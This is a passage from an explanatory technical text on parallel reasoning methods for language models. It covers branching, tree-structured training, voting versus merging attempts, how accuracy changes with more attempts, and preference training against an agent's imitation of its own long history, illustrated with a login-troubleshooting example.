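The extra paths add little time. On one graphics processor, 16 paths took less than twice as long as one path of the same length, because the hardware spends much of its time loading the model's parameters and can use them for all the paths at once. A customer who pays by the token would still pay for every path. *Parason* (2026), a later method that runs branches as tool calls, measures delay by the longest branch, so its figure leaves out the computation used by the other branches.

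### Branching partway through

In *Parallel-R1*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to choose when to branch. The model follows one line of reasoning until it writes a special marker, then writes several paths, summarizes them and continues from the summary.

Every path therefore inherits the reasoning before the branch. If the login assistant has already assumed that the tokens expired, all its paths begin with that assumption. ParaThinker avoids this by branching before the reasoning starts.

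The training had three stages. The model first learned the format from branched solutions to easy problems. It then practised on easy problems and received a reward only if it branched and got the right answer. Finally, it practised on harder problems, where the reward depended only on the answer.

The resulting model, which let information pass between paths, averaged 48.9% on four mathematics tests, compared with 45.1% for a model trained on the harder problems without branching. A version with a mask between the paths scored 47.1%, so the gain apparently did not require complete separation, although the two versions also differed in their training.

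The better model branched in only 27.3% of its answers. During training, the branches also moved towards the end of the solution, where the model used them to check an answer it had already found. Zheng and colleagues attribute this shift to the reward, because early exploration can introduce errors once a model is good at the task. A model trained this way may therefore use branches more to confirm its first approach than to look for another. Rewarding branches directly raised the share of branched answers in the masked version from 13.6% to 80.3%, but lowered accuracy on three of the four tests.

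### Training on whole search trees

Tree-structured language modelling, the method that solved every Game of 24 puzzle for Kim and colleagues, trains the model on dead ends as well as solutions. The model generates each branch using only the steps that led to it and the alternatives already proposed at the same point.

The model can avoid repeating the neighbouring proposals because it has access to them, which is not possible with independent attempts. It marks each step as worth continuing, a dead end or a solution. The software searches the tree level by level and stops at the first step marked as a solution, so the result depends on the model's judgement rather than a vote.

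The method did best on tasks with clear rules. On grids of up to 20 by 20 squares, larger than any in training, it found a route 91.5% of the time. Tree of Thoughts found one 42.7% of the time, even though a correct answer in any of its first 100 attempts counted as a success. The tree-structured model also recognized 97 of 100 unsolvable Game of 24 puzzles.

The gain was smaller on school mathematics, where the score was 61.6%, compared with 55.8% after ordinary training. Tree of Thoughts reached 62.3% with its 100 attempts. Software can generate the complete tree for puzzles and grids from their rules, but the researchers had to build trees for the mathematics problems from sampled attempts and a known solution. A login failure is more like the mathematics problems than the puzzles and grids.

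### Ten attempts, two of them right

Suppose the login assistant makes ten separate attempts, and names expired tokens as the cause in six, the stale cache in two and the clocks in two. If the true cause is one of the less common answers, a vote still returns expired tokens. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) describes how voting amplifies errors when correct solutions are in the minority.

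A vote can do worse than a single attempt. With the original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, one attempt names the stale cache 30% of the time. At least one of ten attempts names it 97% of the time, but a vote among the ten selects it only 21% of the time if the software breaks ties at random. With more attempts, the vote's chance of selecting the cache falls towards zero.

A selector that recognizes a right answer does not depend on how often the answer appears. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a formula for this case, which can be written as

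success = r × [ρ(1 − ε) + (1 − ρ)(1 − εᴺ)]

Here r is the chance that the selector picks a right answer when there is one, ε is the chance that a single attempt fails, and N is the number of attempts. ρ is the chance that all the attempts succeed or fail together, as they might if the prompt were misleading. For the login case, ε is 0.7 and N is 10. If r is 0.8 and the attempts are independent (ρ = 0), the chance of success is 78%. If ρ is 0.5, it falls to 51%.

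A company engineer could be that selector. The ten attempts propose three causes, and the engineer can test each cause once, no matter how many attempts support it. Looking up the rejected credentials would rule out six attempts at once.

A model can also read all the attempts and write a combined answer, which can be better than any of them. For example, one attempt at the login problem might notice which customers are affected, and another might find the old records on server A. In *KARL* (2026), a combined answer built from five attempts was better than every attempt 23.7% of the time on one set of open-ended tasks.

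But the merging model reads six versions of the expired-token theory in a single context, and that repetition could influence it much as repeated replies do in a long session. The *HeavySkill* instructions tell it to evaluate the reasoning in each attempt instead of following the majority, and to solve the problem again if every attempt looks wrong. The researchers also shuffle the attempts. With 16 attempts per question, they found the following on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test:

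| Model and test | Average attempt | Vote | Merged answer | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, BeyondAIME | 70.1% | 73.0% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 4.5, BeyondAIME | 59.4% | 70.0% | 68.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, GPQA-Diamond | 85.6% | 86.4% | 87.2% | 97.5% |
| Claude 4.5, GPQA-Diamond | 81.5% | 78.8% | 81.7% | 94.9% |

Merging worked very well for GPT-5 on BeyondAIME, where it must often have rejected the most common answer. For Claude 4.5, merging did slightly worse than the vote on the same problems, and on the science test the vote did worse than an average attempt. The last column is an upper limit for any method that only selects, but it is too high for GPQA-Diamond because the questions have four options, and 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time.

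Smaller models may need special training to merge attempts at all. When Wen and colleagues pasted eight finished attempts into the 1.5B model's ordinary context, average accuracy fell to 35.7%, from 49.2% for a single chain. They attribute this to how the model represents positions in a long text, a problem ParaThinker's design avoids.

### When more attempts stop helping

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, measured how accuracy changes as the number of attempts increases, up to 128. They tested four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. For every question they generated 256 answers, then repeatedly drew groups of different sizes from them and recorded how often the selected answer was right.

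With voting, the effect depended on the question. These are the figures for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 mathematics problems:

| Effect of more attempts | Share of problems | Average change from 1 to 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 39% | None |
| Never right | 8% | None |
| Accuracy mostly rises | 38% | +21 points |
| Accuracy mostly falls | 11% | −12 points |
| No clear trend | 3% | −1 point |

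Overall accuracy rose by almost 7 points because more problems gained than lost, but on some problems extra votes strengthened a wrong answer. In a smaller set of contest problems, the same model became less accurate on 31%. Extra votes would also strengthen a wrong answer in the login case, since its most common answer is wrong.

The best number of attempts also varied from problem to problem. Among the 500 problems, accuracy peaked at an average of about 24 attempts on those where more attempts helped, and at an average of three on those where more attempts hurt. In 78 of 84 combinations of model, question set and selection method, the best number for individual questions averaged less than half the best number for the whole set.

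This ratio measures wasted computation more than lost accuracy. When the model always or never solves a problem, the best number of attempts is one by definition, and further attempts use computation without lowering accuracy. The researchers therefore trained a small predictor to choose the number of attempts from the model's hidden states before the model starts writing. With Qwen3-4B, this cut the total time to between 40% and 79% of the standard method's, and accuracy on each set changed by less than one point.

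A developer could also use the computation for one longer attempt. In a hypothetical example from *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a single attempt fails 16% of the time, and longer reasoning can lower that to 8% at best. If the attempts share their outcome 20% of the time, the failure rate of a vote among many attempts approaches 0.2 × 16%, or about 3%, so separate attempts are better. If they share it 80% of the time, the rate approaches 13%, and longer reasoning is better. The example shows why the number of attempts matters less than how much they have in common.

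### Training on the difference between long and short histories

Separate attempts leave the model itself unchanged. Wan and colleagues, who tested periodic clearing, also tried to train away an agent's tendency to imitate its own replies. Their method, Context Preference Learning (February 2026), assumes that an action chosen with a long history will follow old patterns more closely than one chosen from the same state with a short history. It works as follows:

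1. The software keeps two histories of the same session, one as long as possible and one with only the last six rounds.
2. The model chooses one action from the long history and another from the short one.
3. The software carries out the action from the long history and adds the result to both histories. The session therefore continues along what is probably the worse route, and the training data shows the model situations it needs to escape from.
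4. If the two actions differ and the long history is at least 20 steps longer, the software saves them as a pair.
5. Training makes the action from the short history more likely and the action from the long history less likely.

The method doesn't require anyone to judge which action was better, and it uses no score from the task. The researchers collected 1,000 pairs in each of eight environments and adjusted 0.4% of the model's parameters.

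The last step uses direct preference optimization, a standard way to train on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −E[log σ(β log(π(a_S | C_S) / π₀(a_S | C_S)) − β log(π(a_L | C_S) / π₀(a_L | C_S)))]

a_S and a_L are the actions chosen with the short and long histories, and C_S is the short history. π is an action's probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under the original model. E is the average over all pairs, σ turns log odds into a probability as before, and β is a constant set to 0.01. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss is −log ½, or about 0.69. The loss falls as a_S becomes more likely or a_L becomes less likely than under the original model. The formula evaluates both actions with the short history, although the model chose a_L with the long one.

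The average scores before and after training were:

| History | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 → 59.0 | 48.3 → 47.9 |
| Sliding window | 64.9 → 67.4 | 58.6 → 58.7 |
| Clearing with summaries | 68.8 → 70.8 | 57.9 → 58.3 |
| Clearing | 68.9 → 72.5 | 59.2 → 59.8 |

The 7.6-point gain the paper highlights for Qwen is the difference between the trained model with clearing and the untrained model with a sliding window. With clearing in both cases, training added 3.6 points. Even after training, Qwen scored lower with the full history than the untrained model did with a sliding window, so training was not a substitute for deleting history.

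Llama hardly improved, which the researchers attribute to its weaker tendency to repeat itself. In a crafting game, for example, Llama repeated its last action 6% of the time and Qwen 28%. But both models scored about 10 points lower with the full history than with a window. If imitation caused that loss, Llama should have lost less. Something else in the long history that this training does not address may have held Llama back.

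The training pairs came from the same eight environments as the tests, so Qwen might have gotten better at those tasks instead of becoming less influenced by its history. Two results make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Training only 0.02% of the parameters, which leaves little room to memorize the tasks, still gave an average of 71.0. Pairs from Qwen3-8B also raised the average of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B from 50.9 to 52.7 with a sliding window.

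### When the long history was right

The method always favours the action from the short history, even when the long one contains a fact the agent needs. Suppose the login assistant looked up the rejected credentials at turn 5. At turn 50, it might use the full history to move on to the cache, while the copy that sees only six rounds proposes checking whether the tokens had expired. Training would then favour the repeated check.

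On the household tasks, where an agent most clearly needs old information, training slightly lowered Qwen's score from 61.0 to 59.5 with the full history and from 68.2 to 67.5 with a window, but raised it from 67.7 to 70.3 with clearing. These differences are small and do not show how much the training discourages an agent from using old facts.

The researchers also found that keeping some history helped. With clearing, Qwen averaged 70.3 after training to prefer actions based on one round over those based on six, compared with 72.5 after training to prefer actions based on six rounds over those based on the longest history.

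A developer could reduce the risk by adding the same short note of established facts to both histories before the model chooses its actions. In the login case, both histories would then include the result of the credential lookup, so a difference between the actions would be better evidence that the assistant's old replies had influenced the model. The developer could also run both actions in copies of the environment and keep only the pairs in which the short-history action led to a better result, but this would require a score, and the method's main convenience is that it doesn't need one.
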